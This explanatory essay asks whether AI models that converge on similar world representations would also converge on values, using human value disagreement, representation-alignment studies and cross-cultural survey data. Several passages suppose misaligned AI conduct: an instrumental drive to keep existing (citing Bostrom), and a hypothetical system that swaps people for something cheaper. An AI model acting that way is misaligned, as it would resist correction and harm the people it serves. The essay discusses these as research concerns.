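# Human disagreement about values as an analogy for AI models that share an understanding of the world

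## What does the comparison between people and AI models claim?

Writers on artificial intelligence sometimes compare AI models to people who disagree about values. People perceive and predict the world in much the same way, yet they want different things and judge right and wrong differently. By analogy, AI models might also come to understand the world alike without pursuing the same goals.

Two neighbours are about to vote on a congestion charge for their city. They have read the same forecasts, and both expect that traffic in the centre will fall by a fifth, fewer children will develop asthma, and cleaners who drive to night shifts will lose a noticeable part of their pay. One votes for the charge because she cares most about the children's health, while the other votes against it because he thinks it wrong to put the cost on the people least able to bear it. More data would not settle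 their disagreement, because they already agree about everything the charge will do.

### The terms

The neighbours share a world model. An agent's world model is what it has learned about how things are and what leads to what, which it uses to make predictions. (An agent is anything that picks actions, whether a person, an animal or a program.) Researchers use the term loosely, for video generators and learned simulators among other things, as Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Some use it only for a system's internal record of the present state of things. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define it as an approximation of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. This predictive sense fits the neighbours, who agree about what the charge will do.

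A representation is the internal pattern by which a brain or network encodes an input or a concept. In an artificial network, the pattern is a long list of numbers, one for the activity of each artificial neuron, and the list can be treated as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* describes a language model in which the arrow for "dog" is close to those for "pet", "bark" and "furry", and far from the one for "molasses". Comparing the raw numbers of two separate networks is meaningless, so researchers check whether both networks place the same words near one another. Even if two models matched on every word in the dictionary, including "cruel" and "fair", researchers still wouldn't know whether either model does anything to prevent cruelty.

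A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake, as the first neighbour wants healthy children. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it leads to something else it wants. Both neighbours want to reach the polling station before it closes, but only so that they can vote. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different final goals will often share instrumental ones, such as staying in existence long enough to act. Similar conduct is therefore poor evidence of similar final values, just as seeing both neighbours in the queue to vote doesn't show which way either will vote.

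In machine learning, a policy is the rule, explicit or learned, by which an agent picks actions in each situation. A reward function scores outcomes and so shapes what a learning agent comes to do. In Zhu's notation, slightly simplified, the next state of the world s′ has the probability p(s′ | s, a, e), given the present state s, the action a and the environment e. This probability does not depend on the goal g, which appears only in the reward, r_g(s, a), and in the policy, π(a | h, g), which gives the probability of each action from the goal and the history h of what the agent has seen and done. The neighbours have the same p but different goals, so one marks yes and the other marks no.

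The notation is slightly oversimplified because it assumes that someone gives the agent its goal, along with a reward that measures progress towards it. A trained system may instead pursue something that merely correlated with the reward during training, which is one reason to distinguish "reward function" from "final value".

Developers build language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, in two stages. They first train a base model only to predict text. Because so much text describes events, actions and their consequences, the model can learn a good deal about the world this way. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant with a particular character. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, notes that developers increasingly use post-training to improve capabilities. Roughly, a model's understanding comes from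 the first stage and its character from the second, although each stage contributes something to both.

### The argument, step by step

The reasoning behind the comparison goes as follows.

1. People's world models match closely.
2. People's final values differ widely.
3. So a shared world model does not fix an agent's final values.
4. Trained networks are similar to people in the relevant respect: what they have learned about the world and what they pursue can vary separately.
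5. So convergence in what AI models represent does not guarantee convergence in what they pursue.

The conclusion matters because there is some evidence that AI models are coming to represent the world in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, conjecture that models trained on pictures and models trained on text are arriving at similar representations of one underlying world. A reader who accepts that might also expect the models to arrive at similar goals. The comparison with people is meant to show that this doesn't follow.

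The human half of the argument offers the neighbours as a counterexample to the claim that a complete enough understanding of the world settles what to value. Someone defending that claim could reply that the neighbours' world models may differ after all, exactly where the neighbours disagree. *Convergence of abstractions*, a short outline of research questions, observes that people share concepts like "cat" and "pain" but seem to have conflicting ones elsewhere, for instance over how "freedom" applies to a given case. Perhaps the neighbours agree about asthma and disagree about what fairness is. It is hard to say whether that is a difference in understanding or a difference in values under another name, so the argument is safest where it relies on forecasts, which people can compare one by one.

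The comparison depends most on the step from people to networks, which the human case alone supports least. This step requires a network's knowledge and goals to be separable, as p and g are in the notation, but does not require networks to resemble brains in general. There is a respectable case that knowledge and goals are only partly separable. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026), named after the German word for an animal's perceived surroundings, sets out a pragmatist view on which a good representation keeps the differences that matter for a system's goals and may drop the rest. A bat and a bee would then have world models that overlap where their ways of life overlap and differ elsewhere. If this is right, goals help to shape the world model from the start, and two systems with very different goals might not share an understanding.

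*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* describes a small experiment on networks that learned only about the coordinates of 5,075 cities, using seven geometric tasks. Different tasks produced internal maps of different shapes. Training on several tasks at once made the maps more alike, even between networks that had no tasks in common. The pragmatist worry is therefore strongest for narrow systems and weaker for general ones, because a system that serves many purposes has less room to fit its picture of the world to any one of them. This helps the argument somewhat, since the argument is about general systems, but results about city coordinates may not carry over to ethics.

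The conclusion also depends on the difference between representing a value and pursuing it. A thoroughly selfish man can know what altruism is and predict accurately what an altruist will do. In the discussion under *convergent abstraction hypothesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter says that instincts determine what people are motivated to do, while concepts determine how they sort the world. People have concepts of both egoism and altruism, though they are neither complete egoists nor complete altruists. A language model that has read millions of moral arguments will surely represent goodness somehow, but researchers have to establish separately whether goodness guides what it does.

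### Three strengths of conclusion

People can use the comparison to make quite different claims, and evidence that supports one may not support another.

The weakest version of the claim is that two agents can share an understanding of the world and differ in final values. One clear case is enough to prove this, and the neighbours are a plausible one. For artificial agents, the proof could be one pair of systems with comparable knowledge and different goals, or a sound argument that such a pair is possible. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong argues for the possibility in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He starts with superintelligent agents that have essentially arbitrary goals and exist only in theory, then moves on to ones that could physically be built. He defends a narrow version of what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more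 or less any final goal. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a system some chosen goal would be easy in practice.

Existence proofs are easy to find, even for opposing conclusions. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an essay on how brains produce values, uses human beings as an existence proof for the more hopeful conclusion that generally intelligent agents can follow a moral code to some degree. This proof and the one from human disagreement may both be sound, but neither indicates how often each outcome will occur.

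A claim about likelihood would be that AI models with similar understanding tend to differ in their values. A single case is almost no evidence for this. Testing it requires a sample of systems built the way developers actually build them and matched for what they know, and a way to find out what each one pursues. For this purpose, billions of people are close to a single data point because they all share one evolved design.

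The existing figures for AI models do not obviously favour the claim. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) put 3,000 everyday dilemmas to ten leading language models, and the choices of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match. The 47 people in the same study varied far more, so on the face of it the models agreed about values much more than the people did.

The ten commercial assistants are hardly independent samples, since they probably learned from overlapping text and went through post-training with similar aims. The study also compared the values each model reported on a questionnaire with the values behind its choices in the dilemmas. The average correlation was only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people, so at least one of the two measures is a poor guide to what a model would pursue in real situations. Claims about likelihood, in either direction, need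 better measures than these.

A related difficulty arises in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), which examines the instructions that language models wrote for themselves over 54 runs of repeated self-revision. Safe behaviour appeared in every model. Some models described safety as a value they embraced, while the Claude models, made by Anthropic, treated it as an operating constraint. The same behaviour thus came with different descriptions of its purpose, and those descriptions are only more text from the same models.

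The most ambitious version of the comparison claims that AI values will differ from ours about as much as human values differ from one another. Testing this would require measuring the differences among people and the differences between people and AI models on the same scale. *Knowing But Not Doing* comes close to such a test. It found a correlation of 0.91 between the average questionnaire answers of its models and those of its human participants, which suggests a small difference. But such a questionnaire asks about things that people are known to care about, like security, conformity and pleasure. It would have no question about the main goal of a system that wanted above all to count the grains of sand on a beach, an example from Bostrom. A scale based on how people differ from one another can measure differences of that size but may miss larger ones entirely.

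### Two uses, and two ways to go wrong

Some writers use the comparison to warn against expecting good values to come with understanding. A draft of *General purpose intelligence* argues against the instinctive thought that "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality". Others find the comparison reassuring, since people with different values mostly manage to live side by side. However, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked whether the reasoning that makes AI values look frightening should make other people's values look frightening too.

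These uses require claims of very different strength. An existence proof is enough for the warning, which is only that people shouldn't take good values for granted. The reassurance requires the claim about size, or something close to it, because being able to live with human-sized differences doesn't help if the differences turn out to be much larger. It also requires that the conditions under which people get along hold for AI models. The reassurance is the popular use, but it depends on the version of the claim with the weakest evidence.

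The comparison could overstate or understate how much AI values will differ. It may overstate the difference because language models, unlike children, learn by reading something like a large part of everything people have written. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) stresses that these texts express a great diversity of human perspectives, goals and values, and that one model will give answers implying different values depending on the prompt. A single model may therefore contain the variety of values found between two neighbours, and two models trained on the same texts may differ less than the neighbours do.

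The comparison may also understate how much an AI model's values could differ from a person's. The neighbours disagree about a congestion charge, but both think that asthma in children is bad. Bostrom illustrates how similar people are by asking his readers to picture the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill side by side. Their personalities seem very different, yet their brains have the same layers and the same types of neuron, and an observer might not be able to tell whose was whose. He argues that all human minds form a small and fairly tight cluster in the space of possible minds. An artificial mind need not care at all about food, injury or offspring, which any evolved creature could be expected to care about. Bostrom was writing in 2012, before anyone had trained a capable system on human text, and his guess that simple, alien goals would be easier to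 build than human-like ones looks less certain for systems trained on such text. His claim about the cluster of human minds does not depend on that guess.

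## How closely do people, and AI models, agree in their understanding of the world?

Two brains with the same layers and types of neuron could still encode the world quite differently. Neuroscientists check this by scanning several people while showing them the same thing, then comparing their brain activity.

In an influential early study by Uri Hasson, participants watched the western *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* while a scanner tracked blood flow in their brains, which rises where neurons are active. *Computational meaningfulness as the source of beneficial cognitive biases* recounts that their brains responded very similarly at the important points of the film, especially the exciting, surprising and joyful ones.

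The similarity does not extend to the whole brain. In *Inter-Subject Synchronization of Prefrontal Cortex Hemodynamic Activity During Natural Viewing*, Jääskeläinen, Koskentalo and colleagues (2008) describe earlier research with a 30-minute film clip. Viewers' brain activity rose and fell together in areas at the back and sides, which handle sight and hearing among other things, but not in most of the frontal cortex. Jääskeläinen and colleagues then showed 12 volunteers the first 72 minutes of the film *Crash* outside the scanner and the last 36 minutes inside it. This time, activity in frontal areas also correlated across viewers, especially on the right. The researchers think the viewers may have been following the plot and caring about the characters. However, all 12 had seen the beginning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the story from other differences between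 the two films.

Comparing the same spot in two brains can also miss similarities, because two people may draw the same distinction between faces and houses with slightly different patches of cortex. *Hyperalignment* reviews a method, also called hyperalignment, that deals with this. It treats a brain's response at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension for every small patch. As a person watches a film, their responses trace a path through the space, and researchers rotate one person's path to fit another's as closely as possible. In the notation of *Through their eyes*, they look for the rotation R and scale c that minimise |cSR − T|², where S holds one person's responses and T the responses to match.

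A rotation preserves the relative distances between moments, so it cannot make a person's brain responses to two scenes similar if they were different to begin with. But it could still fit noise. To guard against that, *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* estimates the rotations from three parts of a nature documentary and applies them to the fourth. If people's brains had nothing in common beyond their anatomy, a rotation that fitted the first three parts would not help with the fourth.

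### One word, several concepts

People can respond alike to a film and still sort the world into different categories. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States to compare animals or politicians. Each person got one target, such as "finch", and 36 pairs of other animals or politicians, and chose which of each pair was more like the target. Each pair came up twice. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time.

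Two people answering at random would also agree half the time on a question with two answers, so that last figure is hard to interpret. The main analysis, which is more informative, sorted participants into groups that seemed to be using the same concept, favouring a small number of groups unless the answers justified more. It found 5 to 13 concepts behind each animal word and 9 to 19 behind each politician's name. The chance that two random people shared a concept was between 14% and 70% for the animals, and between 13% and 33% for the politicians. Participants expected about two-thirds of other people to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did.

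In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Most agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but not on whether he is interesting. This suggests that people share more knowledge than the number of concepts implies. Two people may agree on every fact about penguins but disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale, because one gives more weight to feathers and the other to swimming.

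People also understand things differently because of their prior beliefs. In *Same Story, Different Story*, Yeshurun, Swanson and colleagues (2017) scanned the brains of two groups as they listened to the same recording about a husband and wife. The researchers led one group to think the wife was cheating, and the other to think she was faithful and her husband paranoid (Association for Psychological Science, *New Research From Psychological Science*). In higher-order brain areas, including some that process language, listeners responded more like those who shared their interpretation than like those who held the opposite one.

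The two groups disagreed about a fact, though, and learning one more fact could have resolved their disagreement. In *Narrative “twist” shifts within-individual neural representations of dissociable story features*, Sava-Segal, Gralla and Finn (2026) had people listen twice to a story with a twist in the middle, and found that their neural representations shifted once they knew how it turned out. Such effects may also be fairly small. *Context modulates brain state dynamics and behavioral responses during narrative comprehension*, another study of listeners with different expectations, describes the differences it found as modest and reports brain states that both groups shared.

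### The same predictions from different pictures

People can also make the same predictions for different reasons. In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use the example of Galileo, who held that the sun was the centre of the universe, and Pope Urban VIII, who held that the Earth was. They measure divergence, or disagreement in judgement, as the difference between the probabilities the two men give to a claim, |P_G(S) − P_U(S)|. If Galileo gives the sun's central position a probability of 0.95 and the Pope gives it 0.05, their divergence is 0.9. But their divergence on whether there will be an eclipse on a certain date may be close to zero, because sun-centred and Earth-centred models made very similar predictions about the sky as seen from Earth.

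Oktar and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a difference in how two people represent a thing. They measure it by asking each person how similar various pairs of items are and comparing the answers. Galileo and the Pope were badly misaligned about the solar system. More data of the usual kind wouldn't have helped, because both sides could explain why the stars look the same size all year. The Pope's side held that the stars were always equally far from a central Earth, and Galileo's held that they were too distant for the Earth's movement to make a visible difference. But the cycles of Venus could distinguish the two systems.

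People who agree on forecasts, as the two neighbours do, may still disagree about an unfamiliar case. The same is true of AI models, so researchers look inside the networks as well as checking their answers.

Oktar and colleagues count a person's moral commitments as part of how that person represents an issue such as compulsory vaccination. On that definition, two people who represented the issue identically would already share the relevant values, so they could not be an example of people who share an understanding but differ in values. Comparing people with AI models therefore requires a narrower sense of representation, which includes how someone encodes the vaccine and its effects but excludes how much they care about them.

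### Measuring whether two networks match

The platonic representation hypothesis predicts that neural networks will represent the world more alike as they become more capable. Huh and colleagues proposed three pressures that could cause this. First, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Second, larger networks are more likely to reach the best available representation, while smaller ones end up with various worse ones. Third, networks tend towards simple solutions that fit the data, and this tendency should grow stronger with size.

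A common test of the hypothesis checks whether two networks place the same items closest together. Suppose one network is trained on pictures and another on text, and researchers give both of them five items: dog, wolf, cat, car and bus. For each item, they record which other item the network places closest. The picture network places dog closest to wolf, which looks like it, while the text network places dog closest to cat, since people write about both as pets. Both networks place wolf and cat closest to dog, and car and bus closest to each other. The nearest neighbour is the same for four of the five items, so the networks' mutual nearest-neighbour score is 0.8. Chance alone would give 0.25, as each item has four possible neighbours.

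With n items and the k nearest neighbours of each, the score is

(1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖˣ(i) ∩ Nₖʸ(i)| / k,

where Nₖˣ(i) is the set of neighbours that network X gives to item i. The score ignores distance. If the text network put the vehicles ten times further from the animals, it would still be 0.8. A rival measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the items at once, and reaches 1 when one network's map is a rotated or resized copy of the other's.

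Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher on these measures without being any more alike. One reason is that very wide layers, meaning those with many neurons, show some similarity by chance even when the networks are unrelated. For CKA, this false similarity grows roughly in proportion to the layer's width divided by the number of items. The neighbour score is affected much less, because its chance level for k neighbours and n items is k/(n − 1) whatever the width, or about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,000 items.

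The other reason is that deeper networks have more layers to compare. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks of 12 layers offer 144 pairs, while two of 48 layers offer 2,304, so the deeper networks have many more chances to score highly by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the items, so that one network's "dog" might be compared with the other's "bus", and finding the best score again. They repeated this many times to estimate how much similarity to expect from luck, and counted only the similarity above that level.

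Most of the apparent convergence on global measures like CKA disappeared after this correction. Networks still agreed about which items are neighbours, even when one was trained on pictures and the other on text, but their agreement about the distances between neighbours did not persist. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge locally, and named their version of the hypothesis after Aristotle, Plato's student.

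You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changed two things at once. The local measure captured only which items were related, while the global ones also captured how closely. So they built a global measure that doesn't compare distances. It joins all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of lines, then calculates the fraction of lines that two networks share. In the example, both networks join dog to wolf, dog to cat, and car to bus. A fourth line connects the animals to the vehicles. If it runs from wolf to car in one network and from cat to car in the other, the networks share three lines out of four and score 0.75.

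On this measure, more capable vision and language networks did grow more alike globally, even after the correction for luck. You and colleagues then made distances count, by giving each shared line or pair of neighbours a weight of

exp(−|log Dˣ − log Dʸ| / τ),

where Dˣ and Dʸ are the rescaled distances in the two networks, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. The stricter the test, the weaker the convergence, both locally and globally. But the strictest tests are very strict indeed. At τ = 1, a distance twice as long in one network as in the other still earns half the credit. At τ = 0.0001, a difference of 1% earns practically none. Nobody would say that two people had different concepts of a dog because one of them thought dogs 1% more like wolves. The better reading of both papers is that networks increasingly agree about what goes with what, near and far, and agree much less about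 exact distances.

### From encoding to predicting and answering

Most of this evidence is about how networks encode a picture, a clip or a caption, and it is less clear what happens when they predict what comes next. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the effects of actions in five simulated environments, including a maze and a piece of rope. The predictors all had the same design, but each received its view of the scene from a different vision network. As training went on, the predictors attached to two quite different vision networks became more similar to a reference predictor in most of the environments.

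One predictor, whose vision network (ResNet) has an older design than the rest, never converged with the others. It also succeeded in only 26% of attempts at a pushing task, compared with 90% for the reference predictor. The experiment therefore fits the idea that capable networks converge, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from design and how much from ability.

The experiment on city coordinates in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* tests more directly whether learning multiple tasks makes networks' representations more similar. Once each network had learned two tasks, average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in most of the layers measured. The networks had the same architecture, so the problem of larger networks scoring higher doesn't arise.

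New knowledge did not always fit into the shared map. The experiment added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic to the training examples for a network that had already learned all seven tasks. When the network practiced with angles, it could also use the new cities in its other tasks to a significant extent, but when it practiced with distances, it could use them only for distances. Two networks that agree today might later differ if they learn new things in different ways.

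Language models can also encode a question similarly and then answer it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 16 models 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first tell, better than chance, whether the model would get the answer right. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. In the middle layers, pairs of models were if anything more alike when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906).

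The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). In maths this was reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones, though they admit they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

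These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Untrained networks, with random connections, scored 0.864 against one another, while trained networks scored only 0.612 in the same check. Much of the early similarity may therefore come from the networks' design rather than from anything they learned. The later drop is ambiguous too. A model's last layers prepare its next word, and these models have different vocabularies, so their last layers would probably differ even if their reasoning were identical.

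Another of Usama and Chang's tests bears on whether models use the information they represent. A classifier trained to recognise one model's correct answers from its internal activity was 66% accurate on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers removed the activity that the classifier relied on, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers changed. The models' internal activity therefore contained some common information about whether their answers were correct, but this information had little effect on the answers.

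### Which concepts should match?

No experiment described so far tests whether an AI model's concepts of action, or of itself, match a person's. Work on that question is mostly argument. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, part of a well-known exchange on the forum LessWrong, Wentworth (2024) attributes his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, to differing views on the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is roughly the idea that most capable minds will pick out the same concepts because the world has a structure worth picking out. Wentworth thinks the hypothesis is probably true and that Yudkowsky rejects it, and he gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

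Wentworth thinks this agreement matters a great deal, because if human concepts don't translate into an AI system's own, a system with the goal of keeping humans around would apply its own concept of "human". It might then replace people with something that takes fewer resources and that no person would call human.

Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping than the view Wentworth had attributed to him. He expected a fair amount of overlap between human and AI concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI model. He expected less overlap in concepts about what one can do, and the least in concepts that refer back to the thinker. His example of the last kind was "easy to understand". Easiness isn't part of the environment, and a system with no such thing as effort might have no use for the idea. He also put human values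 and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) in this last group.

The boundary is hard to draw. One participant listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that don't refer back to the thinker. Another pointed out that after a divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while others would say they had. Yudkowsky's ordering seems plausible for apples and effort, but many concepts that matter in ethics may lie between the two.

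One commenter asked whether two random humans would have the same problem. People have different ideas of what "be helpful" means, so if one person became powerful enough, would the other be in trouble, even if the powerful one sincerely tried to follow instructions? Someone answered that people have much the same brain architecture, so their concepts should differ only a little. The commenter took this to mean the difference was one of degree, and asked how much would be too much.

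Marti and colleagues found that people's concepts differ measurably even for finches, yet people give one another instructions all day without disaster, so some mismatch must be tolerable. This doesn't show that it would stay tolerable if one party had much more power than the other. Most people who misunderstand an instruction can't do much damage, and someone usually corrects them.

Wentworth answered Yudkowsky about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI model wouldn't use the concept "easy to understand" in its own thinking the way people do. But he thought it might still need the human version of the concept to predict people, and that developers could use that as long as they didn't expect the model to care about the concept. He also thought he could do without most such concepts, since he mainly wanted AI for science and engineering, and he had come to suspect that corrigibility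 wasn't really one of them.

Another participant applied the same reasoning to values. What people want affects what they do, so a system that predicts people well will probably represent their values in some form. But this participant saw little reason to expect that representation to have much to do with the system's own values.

There is also an argument that AI models' concepts will become less like ours as the models improve. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one commenter suggested that a system that predicts much better than we do would need different concepts, as a physicist needs concepts that a cook doesn't. Such systems might agree closely with one another but less and less with us. The experiments on convergence between networks can't rule this out, because they don't compare networks with people.

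### How much is shared

People agree most about what they see and hear, and about plain facts concerning familiar things, such as whether a seal has feathers. They agree less about how to group things and what a story is about, although supplying a missing fact can sometimes resolve a disagreement about a story. The argument's first premise is therefore sound for forecasts but much less safe for concepts such as fairness. Marti and colleagues' results on concepts of politicians suggest that people may disagree about what such concepts mean without noticing.

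The strongest evidence of agreement among AI models is about which things belong together. Some early evidence suggests that models also agree when predicting simple physical events, at least if their networks have similar designs. It is still uncertain whether models reason alike, and researchers have barely tested whether they share concepts of action or of themselves. Models will probably come to share knowledge of what people value, because it helps predict what people do.

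## How far do people's values differ once they agree on the facts?

The argument's second premise is that people's final values differ widely. The two neighbours are invented, so they aren't evidence for this, and real people who vote differently may disagree about asthma rates as well as about fairness. Researchers have spent decades asking people around the world what matters to them. Their results are a good guide to how much people's stated values differ, but they are much less useful for explaining why.

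### Differences between countries and within them

Researchers for the World Values Survey have questioned large samples of adults in many countries since 1981. By 2022, they had answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries that had taken part more than once. National averages moved further apart over this period on 27 of the 40 questions about values that were asked in every round. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality can be justified, by 61% on whether euthanasia can, and by 42% on the importance of obedience in children.

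Some countries moved in opposite directions. Between the first and last surveys in each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. The overall gap between countries widened most clearly in the first five of the survey's seven rounds and then levelled off, so it may not keep growing. Countries in the same region became more alike.

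But national averages can hide a lot of disagreement. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries about their patience, altruism, trust, willingness to take risks, and readiness to return favours and punish unfairness. It measured altruism by asking people how willing they were to give to good causes and how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros. It then split the variation among individuals into differences between countries and differences within them.

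Suppose two people in one country score 1 and 7 for altruism, and two people in another score 3 and 9. The national averages are 4 and 6, each one point from the overall average of 5, so the variance between countries is 1. Each person is three points from their country's average, so the variance within countries is 9. Differences between countries therefore account for a tenth of the total variance.

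Country accounted for 12.3% of the variation in altruism, 13.5% in patience and 7% in willingness to punish or take revenge. Most of the variation was among people who lived in the same country. Even so, for each trait, the difference in national averages was statistically significant for roughly four-fifths of the 2,850 possible pairs of countries.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, combined three international data sets covering about 169,000 people, each measuring values differently. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries, and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) report in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* that, on Fischer and Schwartz's figures, country explains on average only 2–12% of the differences between individuals. That is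 close to what Falk and colleagues found using quite different questions.

The share of variation within countries is probably somewhat inflated, because people who misread a question or answer carelessly add to the variation within their country, while their errors mostly cancel out in the national average. The split also doesn't show how large the total variation is, so two people in the same country might have opposite priorities or nearly the same ones.

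### A common order of values

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) studied which values matter most to people. They asked people to rate more than 50 values as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). They grouped the values into ten types and averaged the ratings from 13 samples, each at least roughly representative of the adults in a country or a region within it.

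Benevolence, which includes being helpful, honest and loyal to the people around one, came first. Self-direction (such as freedom and creativity) and universalism (such as justice and equality for everyone) tied for second. Security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and tradition followed, and power came last. The correlation between each country's ratings and the average of the other countries' ratings had a mean of 0.92, and the lowest, for Chile, was 0.80. About 14,000 school teachers in 56 countries and 19,000 students in 54 gave almost the same order.

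Schwartz and Bardi argue that people weren't simply saying what sounds good, because ratings on this questionnaire correlate with behaviour, including how people vote and which subjects they choose at university. In Finland and Israel, people who liked to present themselves favourably were also no more likely than others to rate values as important.

Black African teachers and students were the main exception. They put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance. The correlation with the worldwide average was only 0.80 for the teachers and 0.73 for the students. In a few of these samples, people's answers didn't clearly distinguish some of the value types, so the data are less reliable. But the African samples correlated with one another at 0.92 and 0.94, and careless or confused answers alone are unlikely to produce such close agreement.

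Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the common order reflects what groups need to function. Members have to cooperate, work and get some satisfaction for themselves, so adults everywhere encourage children to adopt values that make this possible. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) similarly claim in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation.

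In *Is it good to cooperate?*, Curry and colleagues predict that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. They tested this on 60 societies and found approval for such behaviour across them. This is good evidence against the idea that societies invent their moralities from scratch, but it doesn't show whether societies that approve of both helping kin and deferring to superiors would agree about what a soldier should do when deferring to his superiors would mean abandoning his family.

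Individuals can also disagree a lot about values even when national averages put those values in the same order. If two villages each had 50 people who live for tradition and 50 who live for adventure, their average ratings of the two values would match, but half the people in each village would disagree with the other half about how to live.

Two people who rank their values in the same order can still make opposite choices. Suppose both neighbours put children's health first and fairness to low-paid workers second, and agree that the congestion charge would improve health by 10 points and reduce fairness by 14. The woman gives health a weight of 0.60 and fairness a weight of 0.40, so for her the charge is worth 0.60 × 10 − 0.40 × 14 = 0.4, and she votes for it. The man's weights are 0.55 and 0.45, so for him it is worth 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 14 = −0.8, and he votes against it. On a questionnaire,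 their values would probably look much the same.

### From abstract values to particular acts

Schwartz and Bardi found agreement on abstract ideals such as equality, while the World Values Survey found growing differences over divorce and homosexuality. One explanation is that people who share an ideal connect it with different acts. Hanel and colleagues mention earlier research in which people in Turkey valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported equality between men and women less. In most of the other countries, people who cared more about equality in general also cared more about equality between the sexes, but in Turkey the relationship was slightly negative.

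Hanel and colleagues gave 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom four values each from a list of 23 and asked them to describe situations in which those values mattered. The typical examples for several values differed between countries. British participants, for instance, often mentioned recycling as an example of protecting the environment. In a second study, 677 people could match examples to the values behind them, even when only people from another country had suggested the examples. The participants apparently understood the values in the same way but thought of different examples first.

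Some conflicts over values may be less deep than they feel. Hanel and colleagues cite a Canadian survey in which three-quarters of people in Ontario felt that Muslim immigrants have fundamentally different values from their own. Some of them may be reacting to unfamiliar customs that serve values they share. But people who share an abstract ideal of equality can still disagree about who it protects, as when a woman's family thinks it doesn't apply to her. It would be odd to conclude that such people have the same values.

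People also follow many unwritten rules about what is appropriate where, such as whether people may sing on a bus. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compares 150 such norms using answers from 25,422 people in 90 societies. The norms differed between societies and had generally become more permissive. Societies could differ on many of these rules and still share the same final values. Someone who objects to singing on a bus and someone who enjoys it may both want passengers to have a pleasant journey.

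### When is a disagreement fundamental?

A fundamental disagreement is a disagreement about values that would remain if both sides agreed on all the relevant facts. The neighbours in the example have one by assumption, but surveys can't establish that real people do, because most answers reflect both what people want and what they believe about the facts.

For example, a mother who lives beside a busy road, far from a hospital, may prize obedience in her children because she thinks disobedient children get hurt. Another mother on a quiet street may care more about independence. Both want their children to be safe and happy, and if they swapped houses, each might adopt the other's view.

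Falk and colleagues acknowledge that trust, one of the traits they measured, is at least partly a belief. They asked people whether others have only the best intentions, and respondents who answer differently disagree about what other people are like, not about what is worth wanting.

Religion makes it harder to separate disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. In the World Values Survey, countries with similar religions have similar values, even after accounting for wealth and location. A believer who opposes divorce because God forbids it is relying on a factual belief about God's commands that an atheist rejects. On the definition above, their disagreement about divorce may not be fundamental. But nobody can settle the factual question for them as one might settle a question about asthma, so they will probably go on disagreeing.

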